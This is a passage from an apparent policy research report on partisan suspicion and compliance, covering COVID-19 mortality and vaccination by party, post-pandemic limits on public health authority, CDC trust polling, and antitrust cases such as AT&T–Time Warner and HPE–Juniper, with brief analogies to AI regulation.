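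Before all adults could get a vaccine, the excess death rates were 19.4% for Republicans and 18.8% for Democrats. From April to December 2021, they were 25.8% and 18.1%. After adjustment for age and state, the Republican rate went from 0.9 percentage points below the Democratic rate, a difference that could easily be chance, to 7.7 points above it. The gap was largest in counties with low vaccination rates.

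The timing suggests that vaccination mattered, but Wallace and colleagues did not know who had been vaccinated or what anyone had died of. The gap was also mostly confined to Ohio, where the researchers identified people's party from the primaries they had voted in. In Florida, which registers voters by party, the gap over the whole pandemic was not statistically significant. Among people aged 65 to 74, Democrats had the higher excess death rate.

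How large the gap looks also depends on whether it is given in percentage points or as a share of the Democratic rate. The 7.7 points amount to 43% of the Democratic rate. An earlier working paper by the same researchers, *Excess Death Rates for Republicans and Democrats During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, estimated a gap of 10.4 points, or 153% of the Democratic rate. That percentage was so much higher mainly because the working paper put the Democratic rate at only about 7%. The gap in percentage points is a better guide because it changed much less between the two versions.

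### Why Republicans and Democrats behaved differently

#### Where people lived and how healthy they were

Democrats are more likely to live in dense cities, where the virus spread first, so they initially had more reason to stay at home. They were also more likely to live under strict rules. Allcott and colleagues found that the gap in movement narrowed only slightly when they compared counties in the same state, which largely removes differences in state policy. It narrowed more when they also controlled for density, age, local cases and deaths, occupations and weather, but did not disappear. With the same controls, they found no similar gap in 2019.

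In studies of deaths, it is harder to separate the effects of state rules from those of compliance. *The evolving roles of US political partisanship and social vulnerability* reports that the pandemic first affected Democratic-leaning urban counties, but that between October 2020 and February 2021, Republican-leaning counties with loose mask mandates had death rates up to three times as high as Democratic-leaning counties. Some of that difference may come from governors' decisions rather than residents' reactions to them, since people who don't wear masks where no rule requires them are not breaking a rule.

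Political differences in health also predate COVID-19. *The political polarization of health outcomes in the USA* finds that ideology became more predictive of health during the 2010s, although it was consistently significantly related to mortality only after 2020. Republicans in Ohio may have had more chronic illness or worse insurance than Democrats of the same age. But those differences could explain the results of Wallace and colleagues only if they started causing many more deaths in 2021. That is possible, because new variants of the virus may have affected people with particular illnesses more severely.

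#### News and beliefs about danger

In an April 2020 survey, Allcott and colleagues asked 2,000 Americans how likely they were to catch COVID-19 within a month if they took no precautions. Strong Democrats said 60.5% on average and strong Republicans said 49.6%. Democrats also predicted more cases nationally, and offering people money for accurate predictions did not reduce the difference. Respondents seem to have believed their answers rather than giving them out of party loyalty.

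The differences in that survey were smaller when the researchers allowed for people's news sources. But people choose news that suits their views, so this does not prove that news changed anyone's behaviour. *Cable news and COVID-19 vaccine uptake* (Pinna, Picard and Goessmann, 2022) avoids this problem by using channel numbers. Casual viewers watch more of a channel when it has a low number in the cable listings, and these numbers differ from place to place for reasons unrelated to residents' politics. Researchers can therefore compare otherwise similar counties where Fox News has a lower or higher number.

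Pinna and colleagues estimate that one additional hour of Fox News per household per week reduced full vaccinations by 0.35 to 0.76 per 100 people each week in May and June 2021. The effect appeared only among people under 65, who were at lower risk from the disease. They found no significant effect for CNN or MSNBC, but the listings poorly predicted how much people watched those channels, so the estimates for them are much less reliable.

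This is strong evidence that media coverage affected vaccination, at least among casual viewers. The effect persisted after controlling for how counties had voted, so it was probably not just a sign of Republican loyalty. But Fox News presented several arguments at once. Some programmes portrayed the vaccines as dangerous and others criticised lobbying by drug companies, so the study cannot show whether claims about risk or about motives persuaded people.

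Even experts interpreted evidence differently according to their politics. In Levin, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), *The political polarization of COVID-19 treatments among physicians and laypeople*, conservative critical care doctors were about five times as likely as their liberal and moderate colleagues to say they would give a hypothetical patient hydroxychloroquine. Preferences for particular cable news channels accounted for about 28% of the relationship between ideology and beliefs on the eight questions where those preferences mattered.

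Levin and colleagues also measured suspicion directly, by having doctors and members of the public read about a real trial in which the drug ivermectin did not help COVID-19 patients. Some saw the drug's name, while others saw only the code "GL-22". Naming ivermectin made conservatives more inclined, relative to liberals, to think that the trial's researchers were biased. This result was clear for doctors and the public combined but inconclusive for doctors alone. The experiment shows that political associations can make people suspect those who produce evidence, but it did not test whether this suspicion affects what people do.

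#### Dislike of rules

Some people may have accepted that the virus was dangerous but disliked being told what to do. *Association of Republican partisanship with US citizens’ mobility* (Barbalat and Franck, 2022) found that Republican partisanship was associated with more movement when restrictions tightened but less movement when deaths rose.

Republicans became more cautious as more people died, which suggests they had not simply dismissed the danger. This is closer to reactance, in which people resist a rule while still responding to the threat. It is also consistent with suspicion of the officials who made the rules. Movement data cannot distinguish someone who resents any curfew from someone who thinks the governor imposed this one for political gain.

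Fear of the disease may have mattered more than opinions of the government. In Palace and colleagues' mid-2020 survey, fear was the only significant predictor of whether people took protective measures. People who held the president or federal government responsible for the response rated that authority's legitimacy lower than people who held state or local officials responsible. The sample was unrepresentative, but the result suggests that people can protect themselves without respecting the authority that asks them to.

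#### Few studies measure polarization itself

Most of these studies record how people or counties voted, not how people felt about the other party. In *Polarization and health-related behaviors and outcomes during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Ipekci, Filsinger and colleagues (2025) looked for research that measured polarization directly, either as distance between political views or as dislike of opponents. They screened 2,021 articles, read 148 in full and included only nine. Of the articles they read in full and rejected, 73 had not assessed polarization and 31 had measured only party identity.

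Four of the nine studies linked greater distance between political views to lower vaccination or less intention to get vaccinated. In one American study from 2021, Republicans' odds of intending to get vaccinated were about a tenth of Democrats' among people who perceived high polarization. Among people who perceived little polarization, Republicans' odds were about three-fifths of Democrats', a difference that could have been due to chance.

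Results for dislike of the other party were mixed. In one study of Americans whose state had a governor from the opposing party, those who were polarized reported following slightly more protective measures than the others, a difference of 0.23 out of nine. If hostility generally led people to disobey the other side's officials, the polarized group should have reported following fewer.

All nine studies measured people at one point in time, so they cannot establish whether polarization changed behaviour or the other way round. Disliking a party also differs from suspecting the motive behind a particular rule.

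### Canada, Brazil and presidential alignment

Party differences in pandemic behaviour were not inevitable. In *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus*, Merkley, Bridgman and colleagues (2020) read 1,260 Twitter posts about COVID-19 by Canadian members of parliament from the first months of 2020. They found none that called concern about the virus exaggerated. Members of all three main national parties promoted social distancing in roughly equal proportions.

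In early April, the researchers surveyed 2,499 Canadians. Once the researchers had allowed for ideology and personal characteristics, supporters of the three parties did not differ significantly in how serious they thought the virus was or in how much distancing they reported. The most consistently left-wing respondents did rate the virus as more serious than the most right-wing did, at 0.87 against 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. Right-wing Canadians also did less online distancing, such as working from home, but were no less likely to avoid crowds.

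The Canadian results suggest that people with different values can behave similarly when their leaders agree. But Canada differed from the United States in other ways, and the survey took place before the burdens of the restrictions had built up. It also relied on people to report their own behaviour.

In Brazil, President Jair Bolsonaro played down the pandemic. In *Presidential election results in 2018-2022 and its association with excess mortality*, Lima, Costa and colleagues (2024) found that municipalities where he won more votes tended to have higher peaks of excess deaths. They compared places rather than individuals, so the finding does not prove that his supporters died more often.

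COVID-19 behaviour in Brazil and the United States in 2020 seems to contradict the tax results. In the tax study, being politically aligned with the president was associated with greater compliance. Bolsonaro's and Trump's supporters were aligned with their presidents, yet Republican counties took fewer precautions than Democratic ones while Trump was in office.

One explanation is that American taxpayers did not hear their president say that paying tax was unnecessary, whereas Trump and Bolsonaro cast doubt on the danger of the virus. Goodwill towards a government does not help a safety measure much if the government's leader seems not to believe in it. By the time most Americans could get vaccinated, Joe Biden was president and Republicans were no longer aligned with the government. Lower vaccination among Republicans in 2021 could therefore reflect distrust of the new administration, earlier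 messages from their own side, or both.

This complicates the prediction that cooperation will reverse when the other party wins the presidency. Cooperation may reverse for a routine obligation such as tax, but when a danger is new, people may keep the beliefs they formed at the start, whichever party governs later.

### Influenza and childhood vaccines

Suspicion of one safety measure could spread to others that people previously accepted. Someone who comes to think officials promoted the COVID-19 vaccine for political reasons might start refusing influenza vaccines or delay a child's measles vaccination.

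Politics could affect childhood vaccination in the United States even before COVID-19. Ipekci and colleagues describe research by Krupenkin which found that people who opposed the sitting president were less likely to follow the government's vaccination recommendations. This resembles the tax results and suggests that parents' feelings about a government can affect a routine decision about their children. That makes spillover from the dispute over COVID-19 vaccines plausible, but it is not evidence that the dispute changed those decisions.

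Party differences in influenza vaccination are also older than COVID-19. *Comorbidities, sociodemographic factors, and determinants of health on COVID-19 fatalities* notes that in earlier pandemics, researchers found that Republican affiliation was associated with less influenza vaccination and Democratic affiliation with more. A gap today could therefore continue the old one.

Pinna and colleagues found some evidence against a general effect. Fox News had no significant effect on influenza vaccination before COVID-19, and they concluded that its later effect came from coverage of COVID-19 rather than from a general hostility to vaccines. However, their influenza data came from Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over, and Fox News had no significant effect on COVID-19 vaccination in that age group either. The comparison therefore provides little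 evidence about younger adults, the group that Fox News seemed to influence. The influenza data also end in 2019, so they cannot show whether distrust spread later.

A direct test would compare how uptake of other vaccines changed in Republican and Democratic counties after the COVID-19 campaign. If influenza vaccination fell from 45% to 40% in Republican counties and from 50% to 49% in Democratic ones, the gap would have grown from 5 points to 9, and only the extra 4 points could be spillover. Researchers would still have to separate distrust from other causes, such as closed clinics, missed appointments or a milder influenza season.

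Childhood vaccination needs a slightly different test because American states require certain vaccines for school but allow some exemptions. Parents who lose trust may still vaccinate their children if an exemption is hard to get, so spillover might appear first as a rise in exemption requests in states with lenient rules. Refusing vaccines this way would be lawful avoidance rather than evasion, but it would leave just as many children unprotected.

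## What happened to public health authority after COVID-19

Since the pandemic, American health officials have lost legal powers in many states and much of the public's trust. Suspicion that they acted for political reasons could explain this, but so could the burden of the restrictions or the length of the emergency. Some powers also turned out to have a weak legal basis, whatever the officials' motives.

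### Powers that legislatures removed

Between January 2021 and May 2022, state legislators introduced 1,531 bills about emergency health powers and passed 191 of them. Platt, Moran-McCabe and colleagues (2023) collected these bills in *Trends in US State Public Health Emergency Laws, 2021–2022* and counted 65 laws that limited the authority of state and local officials and 17 that expanded it. Twenty-five states passed limits and 12 passed expansions, according to the Center for Public Health Law Research (2023) at Temple University, which ran the survey.

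Most of the new laws (163) regulated particular measures, such as mask and vaccination requirements, and 30 stopped local governments from using them. One law could fall into several categories, so these numbers overlap. *Sentinel Surveillance of Emerging Laws Limiting Public Health Emergency Orders* (Moran-McCabe and Baumle, 2022) gives a lower figure of 21 states because it counts only laws already in effect that limited governors or state health officials.

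Some laws shortened emergencies or let the legislature end them. Others banned officials from closing businesses or requiring masks or vaccination. The Center for Public Health Law Research (2021) found that Kansas let counties replace the governor's order with a less strict one. Utah went furthest among the states that had acted by then. It restricted when state and local officials could issue emergency orders, how long the orders could last and what they could contain, and let the legislature or another body end them.

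These limits would affect the next epidemic differently. Governors whose orders expire after 30 days could still act on the first day of an outbreak, but a ban on mask mandates would apply even if the next virus were deadlier and masks worked better against it.

Platt and colleagues conclude that the laws threaten to reduce the capacity to respond. Their centre is not neutral, because it belongs to a partnership that helps health departments deal with legislation that weakens them. This is more likely to affect their conclusions than their counts.

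Many legislators defended the limits as a way to restore accountability. Governors have emergency powers because a legislature cannot meet in time to deal with a flood, but that is a weak reason to let a governor rule by decree for a year. *COVID-19, The Rule of Law and Democracy*, a comparison of legal responses to the pandemic, found similar concern outside the United States, with people in many countries pressing for legislation that would return control to parliaments. In the Czech Republic, the government had declared a state of emergency unconstitutionally.

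Legislators also restricted governors of their own party, which suspicion of the other party cannot easily explain. In March 2021, New York's Democratic legislature curtailed Democratic Governor Andrew Cuomo's emergency powers. The same month, Ohio's Republican legislature overrode Republican Governor Mike DeWine's veto of a bill that let legislators cancel state health orders.

The accountability defence is weaker for laws that stopped cities and counties from acting, because local voters can remove their own officials. It also does not explain why a legislature would ban mask requirements outright instead of requiring its approval for them.

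The legal survey describes what the laws did but not why legislators voted for them. One legislator may have wanted to help restaurants that had lost money, while another who voted for the same bill may have thought the governor closed churches to punish conservatives. Researchers could compare states that had equally strict rules but differed in whether the governor and legislature shared a party. If limits on health authority were more common in states with divided government, party conflict probably mattered, though legislators could still have been objecting to the governor's policies rather than the governor's motives.

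### What the courts decided

The Supreme Court's main rulings against federal pandemic measures concerned what Congress had authorised. In September 2020, under Donald Trump, the CDC banned many evictions because tenants who lost their homes might spread the virus. Joe Biden's administration extended the ban and then issued a narrower one. In August 2021 the Court voted six to three to let evictions resume. The CDC had relied on a 1944 law that lists fumigation and pest extermination as examples of permitted measures. The Court thought Congress would have spoken more clearly if it had meant to give the agency power over landlords nationwide. Presidents of both parties had used the law this way, so the ruling provides little evidence about partisan motives.

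In January 2022 the U.S. Supreme Court blocked a rule that required companies with at least 100 employees to have their workers vaccinated or tested weekly. The rule would have covered about 84 million workers. The majority held that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration may regulate dangers at work, but not a general danger that people also face at home and at sports events.

On the same day, the Court allowed a vaccination requirement for staff at health facilities that receive federal Medicare or Medicaid money, finding that Congress had let the health secretary set conditions to protect patients. Both rules came from the Biden administration and aimed to increase vaccination. If the justices had been reacting to the administration's motives, they would probably have treated them alike. Two justices, John Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh, were in the majority both times.

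Other rulings came closer to questioning motives. The appeals court that first suspended the workplace rule wrote that the rule's true purpose was to raise vaccination rather than to make workplaces safer. That would make the official reason a pretext, but not a partisan one. When the Supreme Court blocked New York's limits on attendance at religious services in November 2020, it noted remarks that could be seen as targeting ultra-Orthodox Jews. It did not rely on those remarks, because the rules treated worship more harshly than many businesses and so were not neutral in any case.

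An agency can lose a power without any judge finding that it acted in bad faith. The CDC, for example, could not easily use the 1944 law for another measure as broad as the eviction ban, whichever party is in office.

### Harassment, departures and money

Ward, Stone and colleagues (2022) studied the harassment of health officials between March 2020 and January 2021, using news reports and a national survey of local health departments. In the survey, 57% of responding departments reported harassment, with at least 1,499 incidents. The researchers also identified 222 officials who left their positions, about 80 of them alongside reports of harassment.

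Harassment probably drove out some of these officials, but the study cannot show how many would have left anyway. Turnover was already high. Leider, Castrucci and colleagues (2023) estimated that nearly half of employees in state and local health agencies left between 2017 and 2021, and that the departures had begun before the pandemic. The work in 2020 was also exhausting, even for officials who were not threatened.

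The reasons for the harassment are as unclear as the reasons for the laws. Someone who threatens a health officer may see her as a political enemy, or may have lost a business. In August 2025 a gunman fired at the CDC's headquarters in Atlanta and killed a police officer. Investigators said he blamed the COVID-19 vaccine for his poor health, which is not in itself a partisan belief.

Health agencies have also lost money, though the largest recent cut was a government decision rather than a result of the public refusing to cooperate. In March 2025 the federal health department cancelled about $11.4 billion in pandemic-era grants, mostly to state and local health departments, saying the pandemic was over. A court blocked the cancellation in the states that sued.

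### The new vaccine panel

After Trump returned to office in 2025, his health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, replaced all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccine policy. The new members voted to weaken the recommendations on hepatitis B vaccines for newborns and on COVID-19 vaccines. In January 2026, the CDC reduced the number of vaccines it recommends for all children.

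Medical groups sued, and in March federal judge Brian Murphy blocked 13 of the appointees, set aside the committee's votes and suspended the January change. He found that Kennedy had broken a law requiring advisory committees to be balanced, and had picked "distinctly unqualified" people. As in the Supreme Court cases, the ruling rested on a statute and did not depend on a partisan motive.

The government appealed only the part of the ruling about the appointees. At an October hearing, the chief judge of the appeals court said Murphy had not explained why blocking them was legally justified, according to *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026). The committee had not met since the ruling, so the order meant to protect the quality of its advice had also left the CDC without a working committee, at least for a time.

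Critics can see a court as partisan too. Biden had appointed Murphy, the judge who issued the vaccine ruling. In *Murphy's Law*, Turley (2026) presented the ruling as the latest in a series of injunctions by a judge whom the Supreme Court had already rebuked twice over immigration.

### Does distrust follow the party out of power?

If partisan suspicion explains Republicans' distrust of the CDC, they should have come to trust it more than Democrats did after Trump returned to office. Gallup's polls show this reversal. Democrats' rating of the CDC was 46 points higher than Republicans' in 2024, but 12 points lower in September 2026 (Adkins, 2026, *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low*). KFF, a health research organisation, and *One Year In* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and de Beaumont Foundation, 2026) also found large falls in trust among Democrats, but the changes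 among Republicans varied.

| Question | Date | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC is doing an excellent or good job (Gallup) | 2024 | 65% | 19% |
| | 2025 | 34% | 29% |
| | 2026 | 20% | 32% |
| Trust the CDC on vaccines (KFF) | 2023 | 88% | 40% |
| | April 2025 | 70% | 51% |
| | January 2026 | 55% | About 40% |
| Trust the CDC's health advice (Harvard and de Beaumont) | March 2025 | 92% | 63% |
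| | March 2026 | 34% | 67% |

Republicans' trust in the CDC fell sharply during the pandemic and has only partly recovered, even with Trump back in office. In 2019, during his first term, 70% of Republicans rated the agency positively. That share fell to 16% in 2021 and had risen to only 32% by 2026.

Which party held power does not easily explain Democrats' ratings either. In 2019, under Trump, 64% of respondents rated the CDC positively. If Republicans made up about 45% of the sample, about 59% of the other respondents must have rated it positively, even though most of them did not support the president. By 2026, again under Trump, only 20% of Democrats rated the agency positively.

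Between 2024 and 2026, Republicans' rating rose 13 points while Democrats' fell 45. As a rough estimate, if the change of president moved both parties by the same amount, it would account for 13 points of the Democratic fall and leave 32 unexplained. But 13 points would be an underestimate if Republicans also disliked some of Kennedy's changes. This is plausible, since KFF found that Republicans' trust rose 11 points after Trump took office but had fallen back near its old level by KFF's *Poll* (2026).

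The Harvard poll is stronger evidence that the agency's conduct mattered. In March 2025, after Trump and Kennedy had taken office, 92% of Democrats still trusted the CDC's advice. Their trust fell sharply over the next year, as Kennedy replaced the committee and the CDC changed its vaccine advice. However, KFF found that Democrats' trust had already fallen 18 points by April 2025, so some may have reacted to the new leadership before it had done much.

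People's ratings of federal agencies depend partly on whether their party holds the presidency, even for agencies that had no comparable dispute. Republicans rated nearly all federal agencies more highly in 2025 than in 2024, and ratings had shifted in similar ways after Trump's first victory and after Biden's, according to Gallup's *Americans' Job Ratings of Six Key U.S. Agencies Worsen* (2025). But among the agencies Gallup asked about in both 2019 and 2025, Republicans rated only Homeland Security more highly in 2025, and Democrats rated all of them lower. Part of the CDC's decline may therefore reflect a wider loss of confidence in government.

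None of these questions directly measures whether people perceived a partisan motive. In the Harvard poll, 68% of Americans agreed that leaders' personal beliefs had too much influence on federal health recommendations, which shows suspicion of a motive, but not necessarily a partisan one.

In 2026, almost half of Democrats were confident that the CDC could act without interference from outside interests, a somewhat higher share than among Republicans (KFF, 2026). This seems to contradict the fall in Democrats' trust, but respondents may have taken "outside interests" to mean drug companies rather than politicians.

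Americans seem to distinguish an agency's staff from its leaders. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that in February 2026, 67% of Americans had confidence in career scientists at federal health agencies, while 43% had confidence in the agencies' leaders.

### Other sources of advice

As trust in the CDC fell, other bodies began to do parts of its work. In September 2025, California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii, all with Democratic governors, formed an alliance to issue joint vaccine advice. The main trade association for health insurers said that until the end of 2026, its members would keep covering every vaccine that was recommended at the start of that September. The American Academy of Pediatrics kept recommending the hepatitis B vaccine for all newborns after the CDC stopped.

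If the academy and the CDC disagreed about that vaccine, 42% of the Annenberg respondents said they would accept the academy's advice and 11% the CDC's. In a November 2025 poll described in CIDRAP's *Poll shows Americans trust AMA over CDC when it comes to vaccines*, both Democrats and Republicans were more likely to accept vaccine advice from the American Medical Association than from the CDC.

Distrust of the CDC has not made Democrats give up on vaccines. In January 2026, KFF found that 85% of them were confident that the hepatitis B vaccine was safe for children, compared with 61% of Republicans. The CDC had loosened its advice, so a parent who followed a paediatrician instead would probably take more precautions. Distrust of a regulator can therefore increase or reduce safety, depending on what the regulator asks for and who else people believe.

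Alternative sources have drawbacks, however. About half of the Annenberg respondents would accept neither source's advice on hepatitis B or were unsure which they would accept. Some distrust also seems to have spread to agencies that Kennedy does not run. In the Harvard polls, trust in state health departments fell from 80% to 66% between 2025 and 2026, and trust in local ones fell from 82% to 70%. People's confidence in their own doctors hardly changed, at 88% in September 2024 and 87% in August 2026, according to a later survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026).

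Medical societies could replace the CDC fairly easily because most of what it offered was advice, but they could not have imposed its eviction ban, which needed the force of law. Similarly, an AI developer that distrusts its regulator could follow a stricter standard written by outside experts, but those experts could not make the developer's rivals follow it.

Democrats' trust may recover if a Democrat wins the presidency and appoints new health officials. Republicans' experience suggests recovery could be slow and incomplete.

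## Antitrust cases in which political motives were alleged

US antitrust officials, like AI regulators, deal with large companies that can afford to lobby and sue. Critics have accused the officials of political motives in several cases since 2016. Antitrust law protects competition rather than safety, but one of these cases concerned companies that had agreed to pollute less.

Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and one of these agencies can let the merger go ahead, negotiate conditions or go to court to block it. The law forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition. Honest experts often disagree about whether a merger will do that, so officials could favour a friend or punish a critic without obviously departing from the law.

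### AT&T and Time Warner

In October 2016, the telecommunications company AT&T announced that it would buy Time Warner, the owner of the news channel CNN, for about $85 billion. Donald Trump, who often attacked CNN during his presidential campaign, promised the same day to block the deal. The Justice Department sued to stop it in November 2017, ten months after Trump took office.

The lawsuit was unusual, which added to the suspicion. Time Warner made programmes and AT&T distributed them, so they were not direct competitors. The government normally settled challenges to mergers of this kind in return for promises about future conduct, and had not taken one to trial for about 40 years. Makan Delrahim, whom Trump appointed to run the department's antitrust division, had said in 2016 that he did not see the deal as a major antitrust problem.

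Delrahim denied that the White House had influenced him. His lawyers argued that AT&T, which also owned the satellite service DirecTV, could charge rival distributors more for Time Warner's channels, because some of the rivals' customers would switch to DirecTV if they lost those channels. Delrahim also distrusted promises about conduct and preferred to make companies sell businesses, which gave him a non-political reason to reject the usual kind of settlement.

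AT&T raised a selective-enforcement defence, arguing that the government had singled it out, and asked for records of contacts between the White House and the department. Judge Richard Leon refused the request in February 2018. A company can see such records only if it first produces some evidence that officials treated it differently from similar companies, and Leon thought AT&T had not done so. This rule stops defendants from turning every trial into an investigation of the government, but it also means that a company needs evidence of a political motive before it can see the records most likely to contain it.

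Four months later, Leon ruled that the government had failed to show that the merger would harm competition, and an appeals court agreed in 2019. Neither ruling settled whether the suit was politically motivated, since the strength of a case doesn't show why officials brought it. In March 2019, the New Yorker reported that Trump had told his adviser Gary Cohn to make sure the department sued, and that Cohn did not want anyone to pass the order on. If the report is right, the president had a political motive, but the department's lawyers may still have sued for their own reasons.

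AT&T fought the case in court and completed the merger only after it won. It had paid Trump's personal lawyer, Michael Cohen, $600,000 for advice about the new administration, a decision its chief executive later called a big mistake. The Justice Department kept all its powers, but the precedent helped defendants in later similar cases, including one the Biden administration lost in 2022.

### Four carmakers and California

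In July 2019, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to limit greenhouse gas emissions from new cars. The limits were weaker than federal rules from the Obama years but stricter than those the Trump administration wanted. Trump attacked the carmakers on Twitter on August 21. A week later, the antitrust division wrote to ask whether the carmakers had illegally agreed with one another to limit competition.

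Delrahim's defence was that competitors cannot make anticompetitive agreements even for a popular cause. His concern had a precedent, since the department had sued the largest American carmakers in 1969 for allegedly using a joint research programme to delay pollution controls. But the four companies in 2019 had agreed their terms with a state government, and antitrust law gives companies considerable protection when they negotiate with governments or carry out a state's policy.

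The department ended the inquiry in February 2020 without bringing a case. That June, John Elias, a career official in the antitrust division, told a House committee that the day after Trump's tweets, the division's leaders had ordered staff to open the investigation. The department denied any political motive. No court examined the claim, because the department never sued the carmakers.

The four companies kept to the limits and signed binding agreements with California in August 2020, along with Volvo. The New York Times had reported that Mercedes-Benz was preparing to join, but the company did not sign. General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler sided with the administration in a related court case. They may have had commercial reasons, but General Motors changed sides within weeks of Trump's election defeat, so its position probably depended partly on who held power.

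This is the closest parallel to AI developers cooperating on safety, and it suggests that an investigation can discourage cooperation even if it leads to no penalty. In the earlier example of voluntary help, a firm with L = 5 would share information when sharing cost it 4. If its lawyers think sharing also carries an expected cost of 2 from a possible antitrust inquiry, the total cost is 6 and the firm stays silent, even though its opinion of the safety regulator has not changed.

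The antitrust division lost no powers as a result of the affair. The damage to its reputation is harder to judge, since the carmakers had little reason to say publicly what they thought of the division.

### Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Juniper

The most detailed evidence of political influence comes from a case in which officials seem to have favoured a company rather than punished one. In January 2024, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) agreed to buy Juniper Networks for $14 billion. The two companies were the second- and third-largest American suppliers of wireless networks for large organisations, and with the market leader, Cisco, they had more than 70% of the market. The Justice Department sued to block the merger in January 2025 but settled that June, less than two weeks before the trial was due to start.

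Critics alleged that HPE's lobbyists had obtained the settlement. Roger Alford, a senior antitrust official whom the department fired a month after the settlement, said officials were resolving cases according to "political connections, not the legal merits". Twenty attorneys general objected to the settlement, and 12 states and the District of Columbia later joined the court's review of it. They obtained documents and sworn testimony, which Judge Casey Pitts summarised in the *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

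HPE had hired three well-connected advisers. William Levi had recommended candidates for the Justice Department's top jobs after Trump's re-election. Mike Davis was a friend of Gail Slater, who headed the antitrust division. Arthur Schwartz, who reportedly had connections to the vice president, took HPE's case to the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Defense Department.

Antitrust staff wanted HPE to sell the part of Juniper that competed with it. HPE offered to license some of Juniper's software instead, and later to sell Instant On, a product line with about 0.1% of the market. According to Alford, Slater told him that Davis had threatened to destroy her job if she did not approve a settlement. When the staff still refused HPE's terms, HPE went to the department's leaders, who agreed to a settlement within about ten days of meeting its representatives. HPE drafted the statement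 in which the department was supposed to explain the deal's effect on competition, and the department made few changes to it.

The department and HPE had other explanations. HPE said that antitrust officials had kept changing their position and had ignored the merger's national security benefits. Intelligence officials also supported the national security argument. The department might have lost at trial, and its staff may have advised against suing. The department said it had fired Alford and another official, William Rinner, for insubordination. Alford had an obvious grievance, but Pitts noted that the government and HPE did not meaningfully dispute the states' account of the negotiations.

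The court reviewed the settlement under the Tunney Act, which Congress passed in 1974 after allegations that the Nixon administration had settled a case against the conglomerate ITT in return for help financing the Republican convention. The act requires companies to disclose their contacts with officials, the department to list the alternatives it considered, and a judge to decide whether the settlement is in the public interest. Pitts found that HPE had failed to disclose several contacts, including Schwartz's, and that the department had failed to list several alternatives. He decided that these violations had caused no lasting harm because the states had uncovered the missing information.

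Pitts approved the settlement on August 12, 2026. He could not reject it solely because of how the parties had reached it, and he had to consider that the government might lose at trial or drop the case, either of which would leave the merger without conditions. California's attorney general said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement in Response to Court Approval* that the administration had threatened to drop the case, while Pitts wrote only that the government might do so.

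The market figures explain why both suing and settling were defensible. Officials measure concentration by adding up the squares of all the companies' percentage shares. If companies with shares a and b merge, the index rises by

(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab

HPE had about 16% of the market and Juniper 10.7%, so their merger would raise the index of market concentration by about 342 points. Under the government's guidelines, officials presume harm when a merger adds more than 100 points in a market this concentrated. But the combined share of about 27% was below the 30% at which courts generally presume that a merger is illegal. Because the evidence was mixed, it is hard to infer the motive from the decision alone.

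The antitrust division lost much of its leadership. Slater resigned in February 2026, days after her main deputy. The division lost experienced staff mainly because of decisions by the department's own leaders, not because companies refused to cooperate. The Daily Journal's *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026) reports that legal experts doubt whether the law can still police the department's settlements.

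### Political influence across many mergers

Famous cases cannot show how often politics affects merger reviews. *The Politics of M&A Antitrust* (Mehta, Srinivasan and Zhao, 2020) looked for influence by members of the House and Senate judiciary committees, which oversee the antitrust regulators, according to ProMarket's (2017) summary of the research. It found that reviews were relatively favourable when the buyer or its target was in the district of a powerful committee member.

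Companies in such districts might propose less harmful mergers, so the researchers used changes in the links between companies and politicians that probably had nothing to do with the mergers. For example, if a committee chair leaves Congress because of illness and local companies stop getting favourable reviews, their own qualities are unlikely to be the reason. An earlier version, *Political Influence and Merger Antitrust Reviews* (Mehta, Srinivasan and Zhao, 2017), also includes a check using powerful politicians who had no authority over antitrust regulators.

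This is better evidence of influence than any single case, but the influence need not be partisan. Mehta and colleagues found that lawmakers' incentives depended on special interests and voters as well as ideology. A Democrat and a Republican might both press regulators to approve a merger that protects local jobs. The study concerns Congress, so it does not show whether presidents direct cases against their critics.

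Companies alleged bias under Joe Biden too. Amazon and Facebook asked Lina Khan, whom Biden had chosen to lead the FTC, to stay out of their cases because she had criticised them before her appointment. In January 2022, a judge rejected Facebook's argument, reasoning that an official who votes to sue is more like a prosecutor than a judge and need not be as neutral. *"Anti-Monopoly" Antitrust Enforcement* (Moss, 2026) instead criticises Biden's officials for relying on expansive legal theories that had limited success in court. Changes in enforcement philosophy can make the law unpredictable for companies even if they believe every official is sincere.

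### Lobbying, evasion and state enforcement

None of the companies in the three main cases is known to have secretly broken antitrust law in response to suspected political motives. They sued, negotiated, kept to their plans or hired people with political connections. HPE came closest to evasion by not disclosing some of its lobbying, but it argued that the law did not require it to.

Mergers are a poor test of whether suspicion causes evasion, however, because nobody can secretly buy a company the size of Juniper. Secret price-fixing would be a better test, but researchers see only the cartels that officials catch, which makes it hard to tell whether companies that distrust the president fix prices more often.

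In 2023, House Republicans accused Khan's FTC of harassing Elon Musk's Twitter through its enforcement of a privacy order. The FTC later reported that Musk had told staff to give outside writers full access to the company's systems, but that security employees had limited the access to protect users' data. Employees who feel bound by a rule, or fear the consequences of breaking it, can thus keep a company compliant even when its chief executive is hostile to the regulator.

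Hiring a well-connected lobbyist is a more obvious response to a regulator that seems political. It is usually legal, and a company has more reason to do it if it thinks connections matter. But rivals may then decide they need lobbyists too, and the public has more reason to suspect favouritism. AT&T's payment to Cohen did not prevent the lawsuit, whereas HPE's lobbyists gained access to officials who overruled the staff. Neither case shows what would have happened without the lobbying.

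State attorneys general can partly make up for a distrusted federal agency. In the HPE case, they exposed the negotiations but did not stop the merger, though Pitts noted that they could still bring their own lawsuit. In July 2026, 12 states sued to block Paramount's $81 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, which the Justice Department had cleared. They settled in September on terms that critics called too weak (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Judge approves Paramount's settlement with states over Warner buyout*). States had also tried to block T-Mobile's purchase of Sprint after a federal settlement, but lost in court in 2020.

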